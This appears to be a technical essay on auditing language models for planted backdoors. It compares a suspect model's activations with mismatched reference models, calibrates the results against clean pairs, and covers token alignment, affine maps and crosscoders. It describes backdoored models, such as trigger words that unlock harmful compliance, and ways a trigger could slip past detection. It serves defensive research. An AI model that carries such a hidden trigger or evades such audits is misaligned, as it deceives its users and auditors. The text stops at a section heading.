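# Calibrating differences between mismatched language models against pairs of clean models

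## Why a difference between two mismatched models is hard to read

Model diffing compares the internals of two neural networks to find out how their behaviour differs. Safety auditors use it to look for planted behaviour, which someone deliberately trained into a model and which appears only under narrow conditions. The standard case is a backdoor, where the model answers normally until a particular input or condition, called a trigger, switches the planted behaviour on. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a harmless backdoor to test detection methods. Their model mentions whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contains a certain tag, and in none otherwise. An auditor who does not know the tag could question such a model for weeks without seeing the planted behaviour.

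The comparison is easiest when the auditor has the exact clean model that the suspect, the model under audit, was trained from. Every difference then comes from the later training, but the differences can still mislead. In another test by Petrowitsch and colleagues, a model had a backdoor: a trigger word made it comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Comparing its weights with the original's moved refusal words up the list of differences, which looked like evidence of the backdoor. But the researchers had also trained a control model to refuse all the same prompts, including those with the trigger word. In one of the two versions of the experiment, refusal words ranked just as high for the control, so the method had detected training on refusals rather than the backdoor.

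An auditor may not have access to a suspect model's original. Suppose a company submits a chat model with 8 billion parameters and the same dimensions as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but has never released the clean checkpoint it was built from. The auditor needs another clean model as a reference and picks the chat version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the Llama and Qwen designs share a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads. However, Qwen3-8B has 36 layers where Llama has 32, and it was trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, against 15 trillion for Llama. When the auditor runs the same prompts through the suspect model and Llama, their internals differ on every prompt, but almost all of that difference would be there even if the suspect model were clean.

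### Activations, width and tokenizers

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. A model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations for that input.

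Most comparisons use the activations of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a running sum. It starts with the token's initial vector $e$, its embedding, and every layer reads from the sum and adds its own output $o_i$, so that after layer $\ell$

$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{i \le \ell} o_i .$$

The length of this vector is the model's width, 4,096 in the example.

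Subtracting one model's 4,096 numbers from the other's can make two models with identical behaviour look as different as two unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that this stream of numbers has no preferred set of axes. For any rotation matrix $R$, we can replace every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to the stream with $RW_{\text{out}}$, and every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from it with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$. Because $R^\top R = I$, each layer receives the same input as before and the model gives the same answers (leaving aside the normalisation steps, which Elhage and colleagues largely fold into neighbouring weights). But in 4,096 dimensions a random rotation sends a vector almost exactly at right angles to its old direction, so the old and new activations lie about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4, times their own length apart.

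So the auditor first needs a map $f$, a function that predicts the suspect's activations from the reference's. What the map fails to predict on an input $x$ is the residual,

$$r(x) = h^{\text{suspect}}(x) - f\big(h^{\text{reference}}(x)\big),$$

a word that has no connection with the residual stream except bad luck. The auditor can average the size of the residual over a prompt group, a set of prompts on one subject or in one format. Another statistic comes from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features that reconstructs both models' activations together, in which some features belong to only one of the two models.

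### Null distributions and p-values

Suppose the residual on one prompt group is 0.40 (an illustrative figure), on a scale where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is no better than guessing the average. Whether 0.40 is high depends on what a clean suspect would score. Those scores form the null distribution, which is the set of values a test statistic takes when the hypothesis under test, here that the suspect is clean, is true.

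A p-value places the observed value within that distribution. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, define it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a statistic $T$ where large values are suspicious,

$$p = \Pr(T \ge t_{\text{observed}} \mid \text{the suspect is clean}).$$

If 4 in 100 comparisons between clean models reach 0.40, then $p$ is about 0.04.

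The chance that the suspect is clean also depends on how common planted behaviour is among the models that reach an auditor, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean a 4% chance that the suspect is clean. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against exactly this reading. They also caution that a small p-value can cast doubt on either the hypothesis or the assumptions behind the calculation, which matters even more for mismatched models. The assumption here is that the clean comparisons resemble the audit. If the clean models all came from one developer and shared a tokenizer, while the suspect and reference do not, a clean suspect would get a tiny p-value because of the tokenizer difference.

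### Five parts of one number

For a prompt group $g$, it helps to think of the observed difference $D(g)$ as having five parts:

$$D(g) = \text{sampling} + \text{map} + \text{tokens} + \text{honest} + \text{planted}.$$

In scores based on vector lengths, the contributions of these sources do not simply add up, but every observed difference still comes from one or more of them.

Sampling error arises because the auditor tries only some of the prompts that could have represented the group. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. An average over ten independent prompts still varies by about a third as much as the score for a single prompt ($1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$). More prompts reduce this variation, but limited samples can also bias a score in one direction. *Revisiting the Platonic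 Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats the width and depth of models as confounders of the usual similarity scores. Its correction compares each score with the scores obtained after shuffling how inputs are paired.

The map has errors of its own. A plain linear map between two streams of width 4,096 has almost 17 million adjustable weights. If it is fitted on too little text, it overfits to chance patterns, and even with plenty of text it misses any nonlinear relation between the models. The error also varies by subject. A map that the auditor fitted on everyday chat will do worse on maritime law or organic chemistry, because chat contains so little of either. Residual methods depend on the same effect. They find a trigger because ordinary text does not contain it, so the map was never fitted to what the suspect does there. Any innocent subject that the fitting text lacks will stand out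 for the same reason.

Token misalignment occurs when the two tokenizers split the same text differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the example of "1989", which may be a single token for one model and "198" followed by "9" for the other. Matching the first tokens would then compare an activation for a year with an activation for a fragment of a number. Their alignment procedure repairs most such cases, and its rare failures were mainly in chat text and text with unusual characters. The part of the difference caused by misalignment can therefore also be concentrated in particular prompt groups.

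Honest differences arise when two developers use different data and make different choices in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour varies substantially between released chat models, and that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. Outsiders can hardly trace the causes because the developers do not disclose their alignment data. Jiralerspong and Bricken studied the pairing in the example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against Qwen3-8B. They found a feature exclusive to Qwen for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one exclusive to Llama for American exceptionalism. In another pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had its own mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Most of the exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful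 difference in behaviour.

The remaining part of the difference is planted behaviour, the only part the auditor is looking for. The other four parts are present in every comparison between mismatched models, whether or not anyone tampered with the suspect.

It is not always clear whether a difference is honest or planted. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base model and found that, of all 518 groups, politically sensitive topics about China diverged the most. A Llama 2 pair did not show this pattern, so the cause is probably Qwen's post-training. They decline to call the divergence deliberate, because comparing activations cannot establish intent. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise make no claim about where their features came from.

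### Why one comparison is not enough

If the group that scored 0.40 consists of prompts about chemical synthesis, and the average group scores 0.25, a planted trigger in that area would explain the excess. So would a suspect model that refuses chemistry questions more readily than Llama does, a map fitted on little chemistry text, or a tokenizer that splits the names of compounds differently. The auditor can't tell from this one score how much each of these contributed.

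Writing more chemistry prompts reduces the sampling error, and better alignment and more varied fitting text reduce two of the other unknowns. But no amount of work on this one pair can separate an ordinary difference from a planted one, because both are real differences in what the two models compute on the same prompts, and better measurement removes neither. To judge the ordinary part, the auditor needs to know how far two models of this kind diverge on chemistry when nobody has planted anything, which this pair alone can't show.

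Haselhorst and colleagues ran into this problem with activation-matched finetuning, which trains the reference to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts and then scores the remaining mismatch. Two of their suspects were Llama 2 models that other researchers had poisoned so that a secret string of characters unlocks harmful answers. The reference was Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which shares a base model with the suspects but is not their ancestor. For one of these suspects, requests for cyberattack methods scored 5.8 standard deviations above the benign average, and requests about explosives and about chemical or biological weapons scored 4.7.

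The suspects really were poisoned, so the alarm was correct. But the paper notes that two chat models with separate post-training will also respond differently to harmful requests when both are clean. It argues that the effect is too strong and too concentrated to be ordinary drift. That may well be right, but it is a judgement, and the limitations section concedes that the researchers have no "formal procedure to separate tampering from benign refusal-handling divergence". Nobody can say whether 5.8 is extraordinary or routine without knowing how those same groups score when both models are clean and their developers tuned them independently.

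That comparison was within one model family. For two other backdoors, in Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also tried a Llama-3.1-8B reference, which has a different width and vocabulary. The score on trigger prompts fell from between 7 and 10 standard deviations to between 3 and 4. Some of the drop may come from matching only one layer, whereas the main experiments matched all of them. Still, the breakdown would lead us to expect a drop, because the planted part of the difference stays the same while the rest grows.

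### Clean pairs as the proposed remedy

To estimate how large a difference to expect without planted behaviour, the auditor can compare clean pairs by exactly the same procedure as the suspect and reference. A clean pair is two models that are both presumed free of planted behaviour. The difference between them contains sampling error, map error, token misalignment and ordinary differences between the models, but no planted part. Scores from many such pairs, with mismatches like those in the audit, estimate the null distribution. The excess is the amount by which the suspect's score exceeds the clean pairs' scores.

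As of December 2026, no published study appears to do all of this for language models, though some have done parts of it. The control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues serve the same purpose, but building one requires the original model and the training prompts, and the auditor in the example has neither. The nearest precedent across developers is *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). It compares Google's Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, with Qwen and OLMo models of similar size that do not. It measures how readily each model picks up the behaviour when training may change only a small share of its weights. This method requires the auditor to name a behaviour in advance and doesn't involve residuals, and two control models are far too few for a distribution.

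The auditor must first fix the token alignment, the map and the statistic, because scores aren't comparable until then. The next step is to choose pairs of clean models that are mismatched in similar ways to the suspect and reference. In the example, these are pairs of chat models with around 8 billion parameters, from different developers and with different tokenizers and numbers of layers. The auditor uses the scores of these pairs to set a threshold that a clean suspect should rarely cross.

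If clean pairs differ widely among themselves, the threshold will be so high that a real backdoor falls below it. The auditor therefore has to test the procedure's power, the probability that it flags a model that does contain planted behaviour, by running it on models with known backdoors. Without this test, neither a positive nor a negative result on the suspect is worth much. If the suspect's difference exceeds the threshold, the auditor still has to find the prompts that produce the excess and check what the suspect does when it receives them.

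## Aligning the tokens, fitting the map and computing the residual

The residual is an activation minus a prediction, and both have to correspond to the same piece of text. Llama and Qwen have different tokenizers, so the auditor first has to work out which activations to compare.

### Matching tokens across two tokenizers

Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm aligns tokens by comparing their text. It moves through both token sequences together, skipping whitespace and special tokens such as the markers between chat turns. At each position, it converts each model's current token back into text. If the two strings match, it stores the two activations as a pair. If they differ, it adds the next token's text to the shorter string and compares again, until the two match.

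In the "1989" example, the suspect has a single token and the reference has two, "198" and "9". The algorithm first compares "1989" with "198", which don't match. Because the reference's string is shorter, the algorithm adds the reference's next token, "9", and the strings then match. It pairs the suspect's activation at "1989" with the reference's activation at "9", the last token of the window, because by that point both models have processed the whole year.

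Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this alignment method on 1,000 texts from a mixture of web pages and chats. It completely aligned 992 of them for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B. Of the eight failures for Llama and Qwen, seven were chat texts and six contained special characters, such as box-drawing symbols, arrows, curly quotation marks and emoji. Of the nine failures for the other pair, seven were chat texts, eight contained special characters and four contained emoji.

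When the algorithm finds no match, it keeps what it has aligned so far and drops the rest of the text. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this does little harm to their crosscoders, which they train on 100 million pairs of activations. The argument doesn't apply to an auditor who scores groups of ten prompts, because losing one prompt removes a tenth of the group. A trigger made of emoji or unusual characters could even be dropped from the comparison, along with everything after it. Skipping only the stretch that fails would be safer. *CSD* (2026), which aligns tokenizers to train one model on another's predictions, does this by comparing character positions in the original text. It marks unmatched stretches as invalid and continues.

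The failure rate also depends on the text. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the same algorithm to four clean models at once and ran it on English educational web pages. The algorithm aligned 11,495 of 11,504 chunks completely, a failure rate about a tenth of the one above. Seven of the nine failures were words or phrases in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, and the other two were 17-digit strings from article identifiers. Educational web pages contain few emoji and no chat formatting, which probably explains much of the drop in failures. An auditor should therefore measure the aligned share of tokens on the audit's own prompts, separately for each prompt group.

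*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) pairs activations by cutting the text wherever both tokenizers have a boundary and pooling the activations inside each span, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken take only the last activation in each. A stricter option is to use only strings that are a single token for every model. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, did this for a group of models and had 3,471 strings, but adding one model with a small non-Latin vocabulary cut the number to 152. Window matching loses far less text, but it skips special tokens, so it never compares the chat markers at the end of a prompt and misses anything that the suspect computes only there.

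### Layers, scale and outliers

The auditor must also choose which layer of the reference to compare with which layer of the suspect. Layer 16 of a 32-layer model may not correspond to layer 16 of a 36-layer model. Jiralerspong and Bricken used layers near the middle of each model, such as layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer that matched it best. They compared layers using singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which reduces each layer's activations to their main directions of variation, then measures how strongly the best-matched combinations of those directions correlate. For Google's Gemma 2 models, this method paired layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter version with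 layer 33 of the 9-billion-parameter version.

Either rule will do as long as the auditor applies the same one to every pair, because the choice affects the results. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary of features shared by four models and used each model's features to reconstruct the activations of the others. The reconstructions explained 60% of the variance on average at about 85% of the models' depth, and 65% at about half depth. If the auditor compared the suspect late in the network and the clean pairs in the middle, a difference of this size could be mistaken for planted behaviour.

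Activations also differ in scale. The median length of an activation vector varies by three orders of magnitude across the four models of Ognev and colleagues. Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply each model's activations by a constant that brings the median length to $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two models' widths. This target length is 64 for two models of width 4,096. Without this step, the model with longer vectors would dominate a crosscoder's training.

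*NinaXander* (2026), which connects two frozen language models, goes further and standardises each dimension separately by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Dimensions that barely vary then count as much in the score as those that vary a lot. This can change the residual for the same two models considerably, so the auditor can't mix the two kinds of scaling.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that a few activation vectors in Qwen are up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text. A fit that minimises squared error would give the longest of these about a hundred times the weight of an ordinary vector. In training, the researchers therefore leave out any vector longer than twice the median of its batch.

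Filtering out unusually long activations is sensible when fitting a map but riskier when scoring prompts, because a trigger might itself produce such activations and the filter would then remove the evidence. One solution is to drop only the first token by default and report how many other vectors exceed the limit in each prompt group, for the suspect and for every clean pair.

### The affine map and its residual

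The simplest useful map is affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. Write $x_i$ for the reference's activation at aligned position $i$ and $y_i$ for the suspect's. The auditor chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - Wx_i - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2 .$$

The second term, called a ridge penalty, adds up the squares of all the weights in $W$. It limits overfitting by discouraging large weights, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger.

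Chen and colleagues instead train two maps together, one in each direction, and add a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back doesn't return the original. They fitted these maps on 180,000 samples of web text, and only between models of the same family that share a tokenizer. Jiralerspong and Bricken have since used the same method to check whether features from their crosscoders carry over between Llama and Qwen.

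The auditor then applies the map to held-out text, which played no part in the fit, and computes the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - f(x_i) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2}, \qquad f(x) = Wx + b .$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the suspect's mean activation on that text. As in the earlier illustration, $U$ is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for guessing the mean, but it can exceed 1 on text very different from the fitting text.

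For a single prompt group $g$, there is a choice of denominator. Ten near-identical prompts produce activations that vary little, so dividing by the group's own variance would give a high score even when the errors are small. It makes more sense to use the same denominator for all groups:

$$U(g) = \frac{1}{V\,n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \lVert y_i - f(x_i) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of aligned tokens in the group and $V$ is the suspect's average squared distance from its mean on general held-out text.

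Maps between clean models leave much of the variance unexplained. Ognev and colleagues used 1.7 million positions to fit ridge maps between four base models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with one to two billion parameters. The maps explained 61% of the variance on average, so $U$ was about 0.39 even though no model had a planted behaviour. The score of 0.40 in the earlier illustration would therefore be ordinary for these models, although larger chat models may give different values.

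Part of that 0.39 comes from the limits of the map rather than from differences between the models. Ognev and colleagues explained 73% of the variance when they predicted one model's activations from another's through a shared dictionary, and they beat the ridge map on all twelve combinations of source and target. Some of the gain is artificial because their method rescales its prediction using a length computed from the target's activation. Even so, the models probably have more in common than an affine map can capture.

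A large residual may also have little effect on what a model does. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between language models each trained on a single language. At layer 8, the residual was between 79% and 93% as large as the target activations, but 93% of it lay outside the ten directions in which the target varied most, and it was spread over many directions. The paper concludes that a large error can be irrelevant if it lies in directions the model does not use. $U$ therefore measures how badly the map predicts the suspect, and the suspect may still behave normally on a group with a high $U$.

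### The floor set by width

When the reference is narrower than the suspect, an affine map has an error that more data cannot remove. GPT-OSS-20B has a width of 2,880 and DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B has a width of 4,096. A map from the first to the second uses a $4{,}096 \times 2{,}880$ matrix, whose outputs span at most 2,880 dimensions. That leaves at least $4{,}096 - 2{,}880 = 1{,}216$ directions in which the prediction is the same for every input.

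Let $P$ be the projection onto those directions, so that $PW = 0$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the target's activations, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_{4096}$ (no relation to the ridge penalty). Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of 4,096 perpendicular directions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y - Wx - b \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\lVert P(y-b) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=2881}^{4096} \lambda_i .$$

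The first inequality comes from dropping the error in all other directions. The second holds because a variable's mean is the constant with the smallest average squared distance from it. The third holds because no 1,216 perpendicular directions contain less variance than the eigenvectors with the 1,216 smallest eigenvalues. The expected error is therefore at least the sum of those eigenvalues, and dividing that sum by the sum of all 4,096 eigenvalues gives a floor for $U$.

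The auditor can compute this floor from the target's activations alone, before fitting anything. It depends on how unevenly the variance is distributed across directions. If all directions had equal variance, the floor would be $1{,}216/4{,}096$, or 30%. If the $i$-th eigenvalue were proportional to $1/i$, it would be about 4%, and with a steeper decline it would be negligible. Standardising every dimension tends to even out the eigenvalues, which raises the floor.

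A map from 4,096 to 2,880 dimensions has no such floor, because its outputs can fill the whole target space. Reversing the comparison to predict the reference from the suspect would therefore avoid the floor, but it can miss what the auditor is looking for. If a trigger moves the suspect's activations in a direction that ordinary text never uses, the ridge penalty will have kept the map's weights for that direction near zero, so the prediction and the residual will hardly change. It is better to keep the suspect as the target and choose a reference at least as wide. In the running example both models have a width of 4,096, so the problem doesn't arise.

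Direction matters because the models differ in capability as well as width. Chen and colleagues ran the early layers of one Gemma 2 model, applied their map and finished the computation in the other model. Going from the small model to the large one, the error in predicting the next token was 39% higher than the large model's own. In the other direction, it was only 8% higher than the small model's own. The small model can't supply information that it never computed. A clean pair mapped from small to large is therefore a poor guide for an audit that maps from large to small.

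### Training the whole reference to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched finetuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, replaces the affine map with a far more flexible one. It starts from a copy of the reference and trains all of its weights, $\theta$, until its activations resemble the suspect's. The suspect itself stays fixed. The training data are about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In its basic form the loss is

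$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x$ runs over the $N$ prompts and $\ell$ over the layers. Activations grow longer with depth, so the last layers would dominate this sum. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation at that layer. They also match the activations at every token of the prompt, because this often generalises better than matching only the last.

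After training, each new prompt gets two scores, both computed at its last token:

$$s_2(x) = \sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert, \qquad s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The score $s_2$ measures the distance between the two activation vectors, while $s_{\cos}$ measures only the angle between them. If the reference's activation is $(3, 4)$ and the suspect's is $(6, 8)$, that layer adds 5 to $s_2$ and nothing to $s_{\cos}$. The cosine score usually separated backdoors better when both models came from one family, and the distance score did better across families. An auditor with mismatched models therefore has reason to compute both.

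This method uses a whole transformer, which can absorb ordinary post-training differences that an affine map would leave in the residual. With less of that background, planted behaviour should stand out more. But the loss subtracts one model's activations from the other's at each layer, so the basic form of the method needs two models with the same width and number of layers.

Haselhorst and colleagues therefore added a trainable affine layer for their cross-family test, which compared a Llama reference of width 4,096 with a Qwen2.5 suspect of width 3,584. They matched a single layer, at about 75% of the depth of both models. The map went from the wider model to the narrower one, so the width floor can't explain why the signal weakened.

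The two models also had different tokenizers, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not describe how they paired token positions during training. Scoring needs only the last token of each prompt, but training at every position requires aligning the tokens. Anyone repeating the experiment has to add an alignment step or match only the last token.

Calibration multiplies the compute required, since every clean pair needs its own finetuned reference, trained in the same way and for the same number of steps. Haselhorst and colleagues used tens of GPU-hours for all their experiments, so a few dozen pairs of this size look feasible. An affine map needs much less compute and works with any number of layers, so it is the more practical starting point for mismatched models.

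### Prompts that are rare in the fitting text

For the affine map, it is easy to calculate how much a subject's rarity in the fitting text adds to the residual. Suppose that one subject moves the reference's activations by a distance $a$ along a direction that nothing else uses, and that $k$ tokens of the fitting text deal with this subject. Ridge regression then leaves a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{k a^2 + \lambda}$$

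of the suspect's corresponding movement unpredicted. Take a penalty of $\lambda = 10a^2$ as an illustration. If 10,000 fitting tokens deal with the subject, the map misses 0.1% of the movement. If there are only ten, it misses half, and if there are none, it misses all of it. The two models might represent the subject in perfectly equivalent ways and still get a large residual.

Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem. Fitting the map then requires estimating the effect from $k$ noisy examples, which adds an error of $1/k$ times the noise variance to each prediction. When $k$ is zero, the data don't determine the effect.

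Haselhorst and colleagues had a model with a Harry Potter backdoor generate 512 short texts without a prompt, then ranked them by the distance score. The only text related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, came second. The number 13427 came first and an arithmetic statement third. The researchers describe both as essentially noise, so an auditor who investigated the top result would have wasted the effort. Ordinary chat prompts rarely consist of a bare number, so the reference had little chance to learn how the suspect handles one.

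A subject's rarity may harm the fit less when the fitting text covers it at least a little. Ognev and colleagues found that their four models' agreement on which features were active was only about a tenth lower for rare content words than overall. However, those words came from the same kind of text as the training data, and agreement on features is not the same as a small residual. They also caution that averages over all tokens give little weight to rare ones, so a good overall $U$ is weak evidence of a good fit on a rare subject.

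More varied fitting text is the obvious remedy, and it matters most for chat prompts. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps only on general web text with special tokens removed, and list chat-formatted text as future work. Jiralerspong and Bricken used equal parts web pages and chats, which suits an audit of chat models better. But if the fitting text contains the trigger often enough, the map or the finetuned reference will learn the planted behaviour too, and the residual will shrink.

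The auditor can at least find out in advance which prompt groups are at risk. Statisticians use a quantity called leverage, which measures how far an input lies from the data behind a regression. With a ridge penalty it is

$$(x - \bar{x})^\top \Big( \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top + \lambda I \Big)^{-1} (x - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the reference's mean activation on the fitting text. It requires only the reference, so the auditor can compute it without looking at the suspect. A group with high leverage needs more fitting text or a higher threshold, and clean pairs scored on the same group can supply that threshold.

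### Settings to freeze before scoring

Every choice so far can change the residual even when the models stay the same. If the auditor adjusts these choices after seeing the suspect's scores, they can easily end up with the combination that makes the suspect look worst, and the clean pairs no longer show what a clean suspect would score. Vera Zúñiga's study, which identifies a model's family from its response to a repeated token, shows how to avoid this. Before loading any model, Vera Zúñiga fixed a list of 4,090 candidate strings and published a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The thresholds were also set in advance.

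For the comparison of mismatched models, the list of settings to fix looks like this:

- the exact model versions, the numerical precision and the way in which the software groups prompts into batches
- the fitting text, the held-out text and the prompt groups, including whether prompts have chat formatting
- the alignment algorithm, its treatment of failures and the smallest aligned share at which a group still counts
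- the rule for choosing layers, the scaling and the limit for outliers
- the type of map, its direction and the rule for choosing the ridge penalty, or the number of training steps and the random seed for finetuning
- the score, its denominator and the token positions that enter it.

Numerical precision also belongs on this list. When Vera Zúñiga switched from 32-bit numbers to a common 16-bit format, the predicted next token changed for 2% of the inputs in one model and for 80% in another. Most of these changes came from near-ties between tokens. A residual should change less sharply because it doesn't depend on which token ranks first, but an effect that varies so much between models could easily differ between the suspect and the clean pairs.

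For some settings, the auditor should freeze the rule for choosing a value rather than the value itself. A ridge penalty that suits one pair can be far too strong for another whose activations have norms a thousand times smaller, and the best partner for a given layer depends on how many layers the other model has. These values can differ between pairs, provided that the auditor selects them by the same procedure every time and uses only the fitting text.

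## Measuring features that appear in only one model

The auditor can tell from a high residual that the map fails on a prompt group, but not what the suspect model is computing there. A crosscoder can sometimes reveal this, because it breaks both models' activations into features that a person can inspect one at a time.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, built the crosscoder from the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one recognisable concept. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, A and B. Given a pair of aligned activations $a^A$ and $a^B$, it computes how strongly feature $i$ is active,

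$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^A \cdot a^A + e_i^B \cdot a^B + b_i\big),$$

where $e_i^A$ and $e_i^B$ are learned vectors and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then rebuilds each model's activation from that model's own decoder vectors $d_i^A$ or $d_i^B$:

$$\hat a^{m} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{m} + b^{m}, \qquad m \in \{A, B\}.$$

The two models share the strength $f_i$ but not the vectors, so their widths can differ and their axes need not correspond.

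In the original version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty,

$$\sum_m \lVert a^m - \hat a^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big),$$

which keeps most features at zero on any given token. Many newer crosscoders replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_i(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken use $k = 200$ with a dictionary of 131,072 features.

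If only model A uses a feature, training has little reason to give that feature a long vector in B. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}.$$

A value near 1 marks a feature as exclusive to A, a value near 0 as exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 as shared. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the values formed three clear clusters. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and most of these were not immediately interpretable.

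Such clusters may not appear when neither model was derived from the other. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens. One was a dense model and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Although the two are a clean pair, the crosscoder classified 3,226 features as exclusive to the dense model, 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts and 18,940 as shared, and the three clusters were not clearly visible.

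Those counts also depend on a generous cut-off. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature exclusive to one model if its vector in the other model is at most 60% as long. The limit is 20% in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) and about 5% in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025).

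### Why a raw count cannot be the test statistic

In an ordinary crosscoder, almost no feature is strictly exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken picked the 500 most extreme features on each side of their Llama–Qwen comparison. The mean relative norm was 0.888 on the Llama side and 0.165 on the Qwen side, where 1 would mean exclusive to Llama and 0 exclusive to Qwen. At those values, a Llama-side feature's vector in Qwen is still about an eighth as long as its vector in Llama, and a Qwen-side feature's vector in Llama is about a fifth as long as its vector in Qwen.

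Their alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder, fixes which features are exclusive to each model before training by dividing the dictionary into three partitions. Features in A's partition read only from A and help reconstruct only A, B's partition works the same way for B, and the remaining features serve both. An exclusive feature therefore has a vector of length exactly zero in the other model and receives no training signal from that model's errors. In their main experiments, each model gets 5% of the dictionary, or 6,554 features, leaving 117,964 shared features.

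The figure of 6,554 exclusive features per model is a setting, so running this crosscoder on two copies of the same model would also give each copy 6,554. Counting only live features, those that fired at least once in a window of 10 million tokens, is a limited improvement. By that count, Llama had 5,178 exclusive features and Qwen had 5,929. But the training loss includes a term that revives dead features by training them to reconstruct leftover error, so exclusive features tend to become live whether or not the models differ much.

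An ordinary crosscoder doesn't fix the number of exclusive features in advance, but that number depends heavily on how the crosscoder was trained. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B twice, at the same layer and with about 100 active features per token. They got 3,176 features exclusive to the chat model with the L1 penalty and 134 with BatchTopK.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in each model when they compared real models. On synthetic data with unequal numbers, the crosscoder followed the true proportions, so they suspect that something particular to their models or training setup caused the near-equal split. An auditor who took an equal split as evidence that a suspect model is clean could easily be wrong.

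### How false exclusives arise

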